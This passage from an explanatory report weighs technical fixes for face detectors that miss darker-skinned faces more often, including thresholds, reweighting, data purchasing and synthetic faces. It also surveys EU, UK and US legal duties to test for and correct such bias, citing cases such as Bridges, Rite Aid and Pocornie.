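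Suppose the old detector takes 10 milliseconds per image and the new one takes 40. A traveller standing at a kiosk for several seconds won't notice the difference. A battery-powered doorbell that checks ten images a second would be computing 40% of the time instead of 10%, which could shorten its battery life considerably.

### Better exposure and a second attempt

Some cameras are much less sensitive than others to differences in skin tone. Sirotin (2021) described a test of one face recognition program with 11 camera systems. Two photographs of the same person got higher similarity scores when the face looked lighter in the image, but the size of this effect depended on the camera system. The test covered recognition, so it doesn't show how many faces a detector would miss with each camera. Still, it is a good reason to try another camera or exposure setting before retraining the detector.

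If the firm can't change the camera or the lighting, its software can brighten any image in which the detector found no face and run the detector again. Suppose the detector misses 8% of darker-skinned people and 0.5% of lighter-skinned people on the first pass, and the second pass finds three quarters of those it missed.

| | Darker-skinned people | Lighter-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on the first pass | 8% | 0.5% |
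| Missed after both passes | 2% | 0.13% |
| Average passes per person | 1.08 | 1.005 |

The gap falls from 7.5 percentage points to just under 2, and the detector does at most 8% more work. But darker-skinned people are still 16 times as likely to be missed, and they still wait longer. Suppose the second attempt takes 2 seconds because the camera has to take a new picture, and anyone missed twice spends 60 seconds at a staffed desk. The average delay is:

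- darker-skinned people: 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 60 = 1.36 seconds
- lighter-skinned people: 0.005 × 2 + 0.00125 × 60 = 0.085 seconds

Without the second attempt, the average delay would be 4.8 seconds for darker-skinned people and 0.3 seconds for lighter-skinned people. The second attempt saves time for both groups, and more for darker-skinned people, but their average delay is still 16 times as long.

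The second pass may also find fewer than three quarters of the missed faces, since brightening can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. The firm should measure the recovery rate separately for each group, because the darkest faces may be the hardest to recover.

The figure of 1.08 passes also assumes that someone is standing in front of the camera. Most images from a security camera in a corridor contain nobody, and the detector runs again on each of them because the software can't distinguish an empty corridor from a missed face. If 90% of the images are empty, the detector runs about 1.9 times per image and has almost twice as many chances to report a false detection. A kiosk can avoid this by waiting until the traveller presses a button or steps on a floor sensor.

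### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold takes a few minutes and requires no training. The table shows how it might affect an invented detector.

| Threshold | Darker-skinned faces missed | Lighter-skinned faces missed | Gap | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% | 5 points | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 points | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 points | 0.8 |

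Each false detection also takes time to process. If a recognition program spends 20 milliseconds on each box, false detections add 0.4 milliseconds per image at a threshold of 0.5 and 16 milliseconds at 0.1. How much false detections matter depends on the product. A kiosk used by one person at a time can keep only the box with the highest score, so it can use a low threshold fairly safely. A camera that counts visitors to a shop would count false detections, such as curtains, as visitors.

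Lowering the threshold only for darker skin, to limit the false detections, would probably still increase them on brown objects in particular if the software estimates skin tone before it has confirmed a face. Such software would probably apply the lower threshold to a brown wooden door too.

Separate thresholds can also do harm when group membership is known. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from diabetes screening in the United States, which assumes that patients benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%. With that threshold for everyone, doctors would fail to screen 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. But doctors would then test some White patients who wouldn't benefit and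 fail to test some Asian patients who would.

This argument works only if a risk estimate means the same thing for both groups, which may not be true of a face detector's scores. Suppose that boxes with a score of 0.4 contain a face 80% of the time on dark skin and 50% of the time on light skin. With a single threshold at that score, a box on dark skin must be more likely to contain a face than a box on light skin in order to pass. The better repair is to correct the scores so that each score corresponds to the same probability of a face in both groups, although this can't help with faces for which the detector proposes no box.

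### Reweighting the training data

During training, a program calculates a penalty for each error, called the loss, and adjusts the network to reduce the total. If lighter faces make up 80% of the training set, their errors dominate the total. Reweighting corrects this by counting each error on a common group for less. With 8,000 lighter faces and 2,000 darker ones, the developer can give each lighter face a weight of 0.25 and each darker face a weight of 1:

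- lighter faces: 8,000 × 0.25 = 2,000
- darker faces: 2,000 × 1 = 2,000

Reweighting the training faces doesn't change the finished detector's speed, but the network learns less from the lighter faces. If 2,000 of 10,000 training faces are darker and each has four times the weight of a lighter one, the set is equivalent to about 6,400 equally weighted faces. The standard formula for this divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Reweighting also can't add variety, so if the training set has no darker faces in dim light, it won't teach the network to find them.

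Worst-group optimisation weights each group by its error instead of its size. The training program regularly compares the average loss for each group and gives more weight to the group with the highest. It can therefore help a group that has plenty of photographs but a high error rate, which reweighting by size would not. However, some errors can't be removed. If the camera recorded many darker faces as solid black, the program will keep increasing the weight on those photographs and may make the detector worse for everyone else.

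In 2022, Yang and colleagues at Amazon tested reweighting and four other methods on a face detector. They first paid for labels of perceived gender, age and skin tone on about 37,000 faces in the WIDER FACE dataset, with three annotators for each face. At an assumed 10 cents per annotator per face, labeling that many faces would cost about $11,000.

They then trained two versions of RetinaFace, a small one for mobile devices and a larger one. The other four methods were:

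- **Confusion and gradient reversal:** A second network tries to guess a person's group from the detector's internal representation of the face. The detector learns to make this harder.
- **Orthogonal:** The detector and a group classifier learn to rely on different features.
- **Attention:** The detector estimates the person's group and adjusts which features it uses.

The table shows the results for skin tone. Recall is the average over the groups and over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. The spread is the standard deviation between groups, in percentage points.

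| Method | Recall, small model | Spread, small model | Recall, larger model | Spread, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.75% | 1.31 | 70.48% | 0.96 |
| Reweighting | 64.98% | 0.98 | 70.58% | 0.85 |
| Confusion | 64.73% | 1.01 | 70.87% | 0.88 |
| Gradient reversal | 64.95% | 1.32 | 69.51% | 0.91 |
| Orthogonal | 64.83% | 1.12 | 70.33% | 0.81 |
| Attention | 64.62% | 1.07 | 70.26% | 0.88 |

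Yang and colleagues describe the benefit of reweighting as limited and favour the orthogonal and attention methods, which they invented. They base this on the average across gender, age and skin tone. For skin tone alone, reweighting, the simplest method, did best on the small model, cutting the spread by 25% and slightly raising recall. The researchers trained several versions of the other four methods with different settings and chose which to report, so those methods may look a little better than they are.

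But reweighting also widened the spread between age groups on the small model, from 1.54 points to 1.69. A firm that checked only skin tone would have missed this. The attention method widened the age gap by the same amount, and it also adds computation each time the detector is used, because the detector has to estimate each person's group.

These improvements are all small. The spread between skin tones started at only 1.31 points, and reweighting removed a third of a point. Reweighting is unlikely to repair a detector that misses 8% of one group and 0.5% of another.

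### Levelling down

Levelling down would also make the miss rates equal. In the threshold example, the firm would raise the miss rate for lighter faces from 1% to 6%, matching the rate for darker faces, but this would not help anyone with darker skin.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for making software fairer achieve equality in this way, and that developers often don't notice because they look only at the size of the gap. They recommend setting a minimum standard of performance for every group instead.

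In the Amazon study, gradient reversal reduced the larger model's overall spread by 15%, more than any other method, but also lowered its average recall by more than a point. Given the published averages and spreads for gender, recall must have fallen by about 1 point for the worse-served sex and about 1.6 points for the better-served one. The method narrowed the gap between men and women by making the detector worse for both. Moussi and colleagues produced a similar effect when they left women out of the training data.

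Levelling down is easier to defend when one group's advantage harms the other. If a gate lets lighter-skinned passengers through first and they take all the seats on a shuttle bus, slowing the gate for them would help darker-skinned passengers get seats. But a phone camera that finds one person's face takes nothing from anyone else, so making it less accurate for lighter-skinned people would be pointless.

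### Spending a budget on new photographs

If cheaper repairs fail and a pilot suggests that more data would help, the firm has to decide whose photographs to buy. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, treat this as a budget problem. Each group has a price per example and a learning curve, and the developer decides how much importance to give accuracy on each group. The best plan achieves the most by that standard within the budget.

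Their example is an invented program that looks for deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The developer has a budget of 1,000. Labelling an image costs 2 in Country 3 and 1 in each of the others. The program's performance in Country 1 depends on the number of images from each country, n₁ to n₄:

performance = √(n₁ + 0.3n₂ + 0.3n₃ + 0.3n₄)

An image from another country is therefore worth 30% as much as one from Country 1. The formulas for Countries 3 and 4 work the same way. In Country 2, each local image counts for only 0.5, perhaps because its forests are harder to recognize.

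| Plan | Images from Countries 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Performance in Countries 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200 / 200 / 200 / 200 | 19.5 / 16.7 / 19.5 / 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Equal performance | 133 / 467 / 133 / 133 | 18.8 / 18.8 / 18.8 / 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500 / 0 / 0 / 500 | 25.5 / 17.3 / 17.3 / 25.5 | 21.4 |

Equal performance requires 3.5 times as many images from Country 2 as from any other country, because each one helps less. This is what people mean when they say that darker skin needs more training data. The plan with the highest average buys no images from Country 2, yet the program does better there than it would with equal numbers of images from each country (17.3 instead of 16.7). The developer can afford more images in total by avoiding the expensive ones from Country 3, and some of what the program learns from the additional images carries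 over to Country 2.

That plan is best only for a developer who cares about the average. It makes Country 3 worse off than equal numbers would and leaves a gap of 8.2 between the best-served and worst-served countries. A firm that has set a maximum miss rate for every group should look for the cheapest plan that meets it. Cai and colleagues also warn against simply adding a penalty for inequality. A large enough penalty would lead the developer to prefer scores of 1, 1 and 1 for three groups to scores of 2, 3 and 4, even though the second set is better for every group.

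Firms seldom know their learning curves in advance. Cai and colleagues suggest buying data in small batches and using recent results to estimate which group's next batch would bring the most benefit for its price. They prove that this method finds the best plan if each group's data helps only that group and returns diminish. It also worked in simulations where one group's data helped other groups. Always buying data for the worst-served group is simpler but can waste money. If a bad camera causes the misses, that group will stay the worst served however many photographs the firm buys.

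### The price of consent and fair pay

Sony AI is one of the few developers to have published what it spent on photographs of people, which it collected for its FHIBE benchmark. According to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Sony paid three suppliers nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The first release contained only 10,318 images, so each released image cost about $30 for collection alone and $74 with the additional costs. Neither figure includes the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time.

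At $30 per usable photograph, the size of the bill depends heavily on why the detector misses darker faces. In the earlier example of a detector with a 4% miss rate on darker skin and a target of 2%:

- If the training set has too few darker faces, the firm needs 30,000 more, for about $900,000.
- If each darker face reduces the error by less, it needs 120,000 more, for about $3.6 million.

Most firms could pay less per photograph than Sony did for FHIBE, which includes detailed outlines of bodies, clothing and facial features. A face detector needs only a box around each face and perhaps a few landmarks. The paper mentions GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 photographs without people, which cost $1.08 per image. A firm that needs consent from the people in its photographs would probably pay more.

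Sony required suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the people in the photographs received a median of 12 times that amount. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. Withdrawals from a training set could cost more, because deleting a photograph doesn't remove what a detector has already learned from it, and the firm might have to retrain the detector.

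Checking the suppliers' work also took a lot of effort. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a test in which every supplier annotated the same 70 images three times. Sony generally accepted face boxes that overlapped by more than 0.9. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, the company eventually hired specialists to inspect every batch after the suppliers had checked it themselves. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the project took three years and was much more complicated than anything the suppliers had handled before.

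FHIBE's terms of use allow developers to test their products on it but prohibit training, except for tools that measure or reduce bias. A firm therefore can't avoid these costs by training its detector on FHIBE.

Pressure to collect face scans of darker-skinned people quickly can lead to mistreatment. In October 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors collecting scans for Google had targeted homeless people with darker skin in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards. Former workers told the newspaper that managers had instructed them to hide that they were recording people's faces. Google had wanted the scans to make face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone work for more people. It suspended the collection after the report.

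Even with consent, collecting more photographs of darker-skinned people places the burden on the group the product already serves badly. Xiang and her co-authors mention this as a reason to look for a more specific cause first. If a face recognition program performs poorly on varied hairstyles, for example, the developer can work on that instead of collecting more faces from one ethnic group.

### Synthetic faces

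Computer-generated faces seem to avoid the problems of price and consent, and a developer can make as many as it likes for each group. The evidence so far comes mostly from face recognition, and it is mixed. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic datasets, found that training on most of them gave less accurate recognition for every ethnic group than training on real photographs. Programs trained on synthetic faces typically did worst on African faces, while those trained on real photographs did worst on Asian faces. One synthetic dataset, VariFace, outperformed a widely used set of real photographs, but its makers have not released it.

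Image generators learn from real photographs, so they tend to produce the least variety for the groups those photographs lack. *SynthFaces* found that its generator produced too many similar faces for combinations of race and age that were rare in its training data. Removing many of these and applying other quality checks left only about 15,000 of 28,000 invented people. An ordinary image generator asked for a balanced mix of people produced roughly the right proportions, but its faces were much more alike than those from the specialized generator.

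Synthetic faces do not remove the need for consent either. The *SynthFaces* generator was trained on about 50,000 faces from existing photo collections, and its makers do not claim to guarantee privacy.

The software may also learn to recognize the generator's style. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites research in which deepfake detectors learned one generator's flaws, and notes that fairness gains from synthetic faces may not carry over to real footage. A face detector trained on clean, well-lit synthetic portraits could have the same problem in a dim airport. Face detection may tolerate synthetic training data better than face recognition does, but a firm should use synthetic faces to supplement real ones and test the detector only on real photographs.

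### Using a larger model

In the Amazon study, the larger version of RetinaFace had an average recall of 70.48% across all skin tones, compared with 64.75% for the small version. The spread between skin tones was also smaller, at 0.96 points instead of 1.31, but the spread between age groups was almost the same.

The larger detector requires more computing. The small detector uses MobileNet at a quarter of its normal width, which performs about 41 million calculations on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, according to *MobileNets* (2017), the paper that introduced it. The larger one uses ResNet-50, which performs about 3.8 billion on an image of the same size, according to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced that network. That is about 90 times as many calculations, although the difference in time depends on the hardware. Unlike data collection, the extra computing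 is repeated every time someone uses the product.

If the firm only wants more equal accuracy, the small model with reweighting is a much better choice. Its spread between skin tones was 0.98 points, almost the same as the larger model's 0.96 without reweighting, and it needed no extra computing in use. But its recall was more than 5 points lower than the larger model's, so it would miss more people.

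A compromise is to run the small detector first and use the larger one only when the small one finds no face. With first-pass miss rates of 8% and 0.5%, and a larger detector that needs 90 times as much computing, the average work per person is:

- darker-skinned people: 1 + 0.08 × 90 = 8.2 units
- lighter-skinned people: 1 + 0.005 × 90 = 1.45 units

If 10% of users have darker skin, the average across all users is about 2.1 units, compared with 90 for running the larger detector on everyone. As with the brightened image, this works only if the product has a signal that someone is there. Darker-skinned people also wait for the second detector more often. If the small detector takes 2 milliseconds and the larger one takes 180, that wait is too short to notice at a kiosk. In a video camera that records 30 frames a second, it would leave the face out of focus for about five frames.

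## What the law requires a firm to test and correct before release

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States sets a maximum gap in miss rates between skin tones, or requires every maker of a face detector to test for such a gap. Most legal duties depend on how people will use the detector. Some apply to its maker and others to the organisation that uses it.

### When EU law treats a detector as high-risk

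The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main testing duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. A face detector usually counts as high-risk only when a company builds it into a product for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that uses faces only to focus | No | Not on the list |
| Software that counts visitors to a shop | No | It neither identifies nor categorises anyone |
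| Police cameras that search a crowd for wanted people | Yes | Remote biometric identification |
| Exam software that watches for cheating | Yes | Monitoring of students during tests |
| Software that labels people by gender or age | Probably | Categorisation by a protected characteristic |
| Border kiosk that looks travellers up in a database | Probably | Identification of people at borders |
| Gate that only compares a face with a passport | Probably not | Exceptions for verifying identity and travel documents |

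Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, even if another company developed it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law. A firm that sells exam software under its own brand is therefore responsible for the whole product, including a detector taken from a free library.

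A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption probably wouldn't cover face detection in exam software, because a missed face can lock a student out. A maker that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

A detector can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device that sounds an alarm when a patient's face disappears from view. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed this category. A component that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. An outside assessment that a product needs solely because of radio interference no longer counts either, which should exclude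 most wireless doorbells.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that makers need were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to safety components.

Even then, many existing products will be exempt. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Replacing an old detector with a neural network might count as a significant change, so a firm could have a legal reason to leave a poor detector in its kiosk. Under the 2024 text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

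### The duty to test in the EU

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the maker of such a system must set measures and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before release. ISO/IEC 19795-10 calls for similar planning, but the Act makes it a legal requirement.

Article 10 covers the data used to train and test the system. The maker must:

- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination
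- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors
- take account of the people on whom the system will be used and the setting in which it will operate

The data must represent the people the software will be used on, but it need not include equal numbers of photographs from each group. For exam software used by Dutch universities, those people are the students, while for a border kiosk they are travellers from all over the world. The data must also reflect the setting, so well-lit portraits alone would probably not be enough for a kiosk in a dim hall.

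A firm could satisfy Article 10 and still sell a detector with a large accuracy gap, because good data doesn't correct for a badly exposed image or an outdated design. Article 15 covers the performance of the finished system, which must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. It sets no figure and doesn't explicitly require the same accuracy for each group. Standards may eventually make the requirement more precise.

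Before a product goes on sale, the AI Act regulates tests in real-world conditions, which it defines as tests outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, but not ordinary laboratory tests. These rules therefore do not cover a scenario test with volunteers in a mock airport hall, but they could cover a pilot at a working airport. The firm would then need a testing plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent.

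Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. If they control the input images, they must make sure that the images are relevant and sufficiently representative.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, a tester needs to know who belongs to each one, but EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. The AI Act originally made an exception only for makers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to makers of other systems and to users. The change has applied since July 2026, although the duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun.

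The exception applies only if the data are strictly necessary for finding or correcting a bias that could cause serious harm or illegal discrimination, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The firm must also protect the data, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

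Article 4a's conditions can interfere with good testing practice. A firm relying on Article 4a could not give the data to an independent laboratory, and it might have to delete photographs it wanted for testing the next version. A firm can usually avoid both problems by getting explicit consent from paid volunteers, which is a separate legal basis in data protection law. Article 4a is more useful for examining data from existing users who never gave such consent.

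The law doesn't name skin tone, but a colorimeter reading could reveal something about a person's origin, so a cautious firm would treat the reading as sensitive.

The Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, but it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets. A tester can therefore label such test photographs by perceived ethnicity without breaking that prohibition.

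Article 4a allows a firm to look for bias in products that are not high-risk, but explicitly does not oblige it to. A phone maker could use the exception to learn that its camera misses 8% of darker-skinned faces, but the AI Act does not require it to run the test or act on the result.

### Bridges and the duty of British public bodies

In Great Britain, public bodies must already check for bias before they use a system, because section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal explained how this duty applies to software that a public body has bought.

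South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between 2017 and 2019, including at events. Its cameras scanned crowds for people on a watchlist, using a program from the Japanese company NEC. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force's use of the technology on several grounds, including that the police had never checked the program for bias.

The lower court had rejected this argument partly because it saw no evidence that the program was biased. The appeal judges said this "put the cart before the horse". The duty is meant to make a public body look for information it might otherwise miss, so Bridges did not have to prove that the program was biased.

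The police relied on figures from one of their own officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the false alerts involved people he described as "white north European". He reported seeing no bias. The judges rejected this evidence because he had counted only the people who set off an alert. Nobody knew the race or sex of the far larger number who had passed the cameras without setting one off.

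A simple calculation shows why that matters. The officer's figures mean about 205 false alerts for white people and three for everyone else. Suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 people:

- If 10,000 of them were not white, the false alert rate was 0.03% for that group and 0.23% for white people.
- If only 500 were not white, the rate was 0.6% for that group and 0.21% for white people.

The same alerts could come from a system biased in either direction. They also provide no information about missed faces, because a face the detector didn't find could not set off an alert.

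A manager from the supplier testified that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but said its exact composition was a commercial secret. The judges thought the secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not release the police from a duty they could not delegate. The duty applied even though an officer checked each alert before anyone acted on it and the project was still a trial.

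The expert witness for Bridges argued that the police needed to know the composition of the training data to assess the program for bias. A test on a varied group of volunteers would have been more informative, since detectors trained on the same photographs can have very different accuracy gaps between groups. The judges' wording allows for such a test, because they criticised the police for not checking the program "either directly or by way of independent verification".

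The duty covers how a public body makes a decision, not the outcome, and requires only reasonable steps. The judges declared that the police had breached it, but they did not find the program biased or order anyone to change it. A public body that tested a detector, found a gap and properly considered it could meet the duty without closing the gap, although it might break the separate ban on indirect discrimination. The duty doesn't bind private suppliers, but those that want to sell to British public bodies should expect them to ask for test results.

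### Testing duties in the United States

No general US federal law requires a firm to test a face detector for bias. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair" business practices, meaning those that cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In December 2023, it used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

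Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches and that these were more likely in shops in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. Staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, gave it poor-quality photographs and did not monitor its errors.

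Under its settlement with the FTC, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for security for five years. It also had to assess and test any similar system it used later, and stop using it if it could not control the risks. The case suggests that a business may break federal law by using an untested system that can do people serious harm. But no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and the order bound only Rite Aid. The case also concerned false matches in face recognition, whereas a camera that sometimes fails to focus on a dark-skinned person would probably not cause harm that the FTC considers substantial.

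Since July 2021, Washington State has had more specific rules for state and local agencies that use face recognition. Before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, an agency must test it under the conditions in which it will operate. The agency must also require its supplier to let outsiders run reasonable independent tests for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. These groups can be defined by skin tone, as well as by race, ethnicity, gender, age or disability.

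These rules cover a face detector only as part of a system that identifies, verifies or persistently tracks people. They don't apply to private users, to software that unlocks a phone, or to agencies that work with the federal government to check travellers' identities at an airport. A kiosk like the one that failed 44 volunteers could therefore not be covered by one of the few American laws that require this kind of test.

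### The duty to disclose results

In the EU, the instructions for a high-risk system will have to state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, they will also have to describe how well the system performs on the particular groups it is meant for. The law doesn't specify what a face detector's maker must report, but reporting only an average would be hard to defend if the maker knew that miss rates differed widely between skin tones.

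If another firm supplied the detector, the company that sells the finished product may not have this information, so the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt. OpenCV's developers, for example, would not have to give a kiosk maker miss rates by skin tone for the Haar cascade that Cook and colleagues suspected in the kiosk trial, so the kiosk maker would have to measure them itself.

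American law doesn't generally require a firm to publish its detector's accuracy, but a firm that makes claims about accuracy in its advertising needs evidence for them. In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, a California company that had claimed its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". According to the complaint, IntelliVision lacked the evidence to support this claim, and NIST had tested its algorithms and found error rates that varied by sex, age and region of birth. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that the photographs came from only about 100,000 people and that the company had used software to create variations of those images.

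The settlement prohibits IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or performance across groups unless it has reliable tests to support them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC commissioner who became its chairman the following month, supported the case but noted that people disagree about what makes software biased. In his view, a company that advertises "zero bias" without defining it must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of the claim. A firm therefore has a practical reason to publish each group's miss rate instead, because it can prove a claim such as "The detector missed 1.1% of the darkest-skinned volunteers and 0.9% of the lightest."

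Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before it took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which shifts the focus towards disclosure. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also removes the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

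Colorado's replacement statute keeps duties of transparency and documentation and certain rights for consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), these will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays them. Neither the original act nor its replacement is in effect in December 2026.

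Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment, housing, health care, education and essential government services among the areas covered. Exam software that locks a student out might qualify, but a detector that only focuses a camera would not.

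### Robin Pocornie and the burden of proof

A firm that has no duty to publish its tests may still need them if somebody complains. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took exams at home during the pandemic using Proctorio, software that checked her webcam for a face before showing her the questions. She reported that it often failed to find her face, displayed messages such as "room too dark", and made her log in again during an exam.

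She took the university to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives opinions on discrimination complaints. Under EU equality law, if a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate.

In its interim opinion of December 2022, the Institute decided that Pocornie had presented enough evidence to establish a presumption of algorithmic discrimination. Its press release, reprinted as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives the reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble on several occasions, and research showed that face detection generally worked worse on darker skin. She had no effective way to examine the software herself, and European case law allows people in that position to rely on general evidence.

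The university answered that the supplier denied any discrimination and that an outside study had found none. But the study was not public, so the Institute could not check it, and the university's login data did not compare Pocornie with other students well enough. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence, and said the case was the first in which anyone had established a presumption of algorithmic discrimination.

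In October 2023, the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the software. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the university had shown other causes for her login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure in the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio. But the Institute found that the university had discriminated against Pocornie by taking seven months to deal with her complaint.

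Glasses and dark skin can combine to make a detector miss a face, which weakens the explanation about glasses. Cook and colleagues fitted a model to the Haar cascade's results and estimated that, for someone wearing glasses, the chance of a miss was 70% with the darkest skin and 2% with the lightest. Proctorio's software may have behaved differently, although Motherboard reported in 2021 that a student researcher had found OpenCV's face detection in it.

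The university's evidence also concerned one student. Comparing her logins with other people's can show whether she had unusual trouble, but not whether dark-skinned students as a group did. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticised the Institute for this reason. Bits of Freedom is not neutral, since it had helped Pocornie's supporters analyse the university's evidence. But according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’*, the Institute itself did not rule out that Proctorio or similar software may discriminate in other situations.

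The Institute's opinions are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages. A court could do more, and it would apply the same rule on the burden of proof. The complaint was against the university, not Proctorio, so an organisation that uses such software should obtain test results by skin tone before it signs the contract, especially as ten weeks is very little time to recruit and test several hundred volunteers.

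### The duty to correct

The EU's AI Act will impose the broadest duty to correct bias. The maker of a high-risk system must take appropriate measures against the biases it finds in its data. If it has reason to believe that a system already on sale does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. But the Act sets no maximum accuracy gap, so a firm would have to argue about what is "appropriate" whether its gap was one percentage point or eight.

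Under Washington's law, if an independent test finds material and unfair differences between groups, the supplier has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The testers must give the supplier their methods and data so that it can reproduce the result. The law doesn't define "material" or require the supplier to close the gap completely.

Discrimination law can also require a correction, usually by the organisation that uses the system. In the EU and the UK, an employer, school or service provider may not apply a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage unless it can adequately justify the practice. If it can't justify a detector that misses darker-skinned people more often, it has to replace the detector, repair it or offer those people an alternative. It is less clear whether these laws also cover the sale of a camera that works less well for some buyers.

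American law has a similar idea, disparate impact, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, telling federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules on race discrimination in federally funded programmes.

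An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. States can also enforce their own laws. But a student in Pocornie's position at an American university would have little federal protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over unintended racial effects in federally funded programmes. She would depend on a federal agency to take up her case.

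The EU's AI Act does not require makers of many common products, such as phone cameras, video-call programs and visitor counters, to make them equally accurate on all skin tones. Neither British law nor US federal law requires this of private makers before release. A firm that finds its camera misses 8% of darker-skinned faces and 0.5% of lighter-skinned ones can generally still sell it in the EU, Britain and the US if the firm doesn't mislead buyers about the camera's accuracy and no discrimination law applies to how the camera is used.

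The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. "EU dates" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components.

| Duty | Trigger | Who is bound | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test:** check data for bias and test before release | High-risk system in the EU | Maker | EU dates |
| **Test:** take reasonable steps to check for bias | British public body plans to use a system | Public body | In force |
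| **Test:** try the system in operating conditions | Washington agency uses face recognition for significant decisions | Agency | Since July 2021 |
| **Test:** allow independent tests | Washington agency uses face recognition | Maker | Since July 2021 |
| **Test:** take reasonable precautions | Use could cause US consumers substantial harm | Usually the user | In force, through FTC cases |
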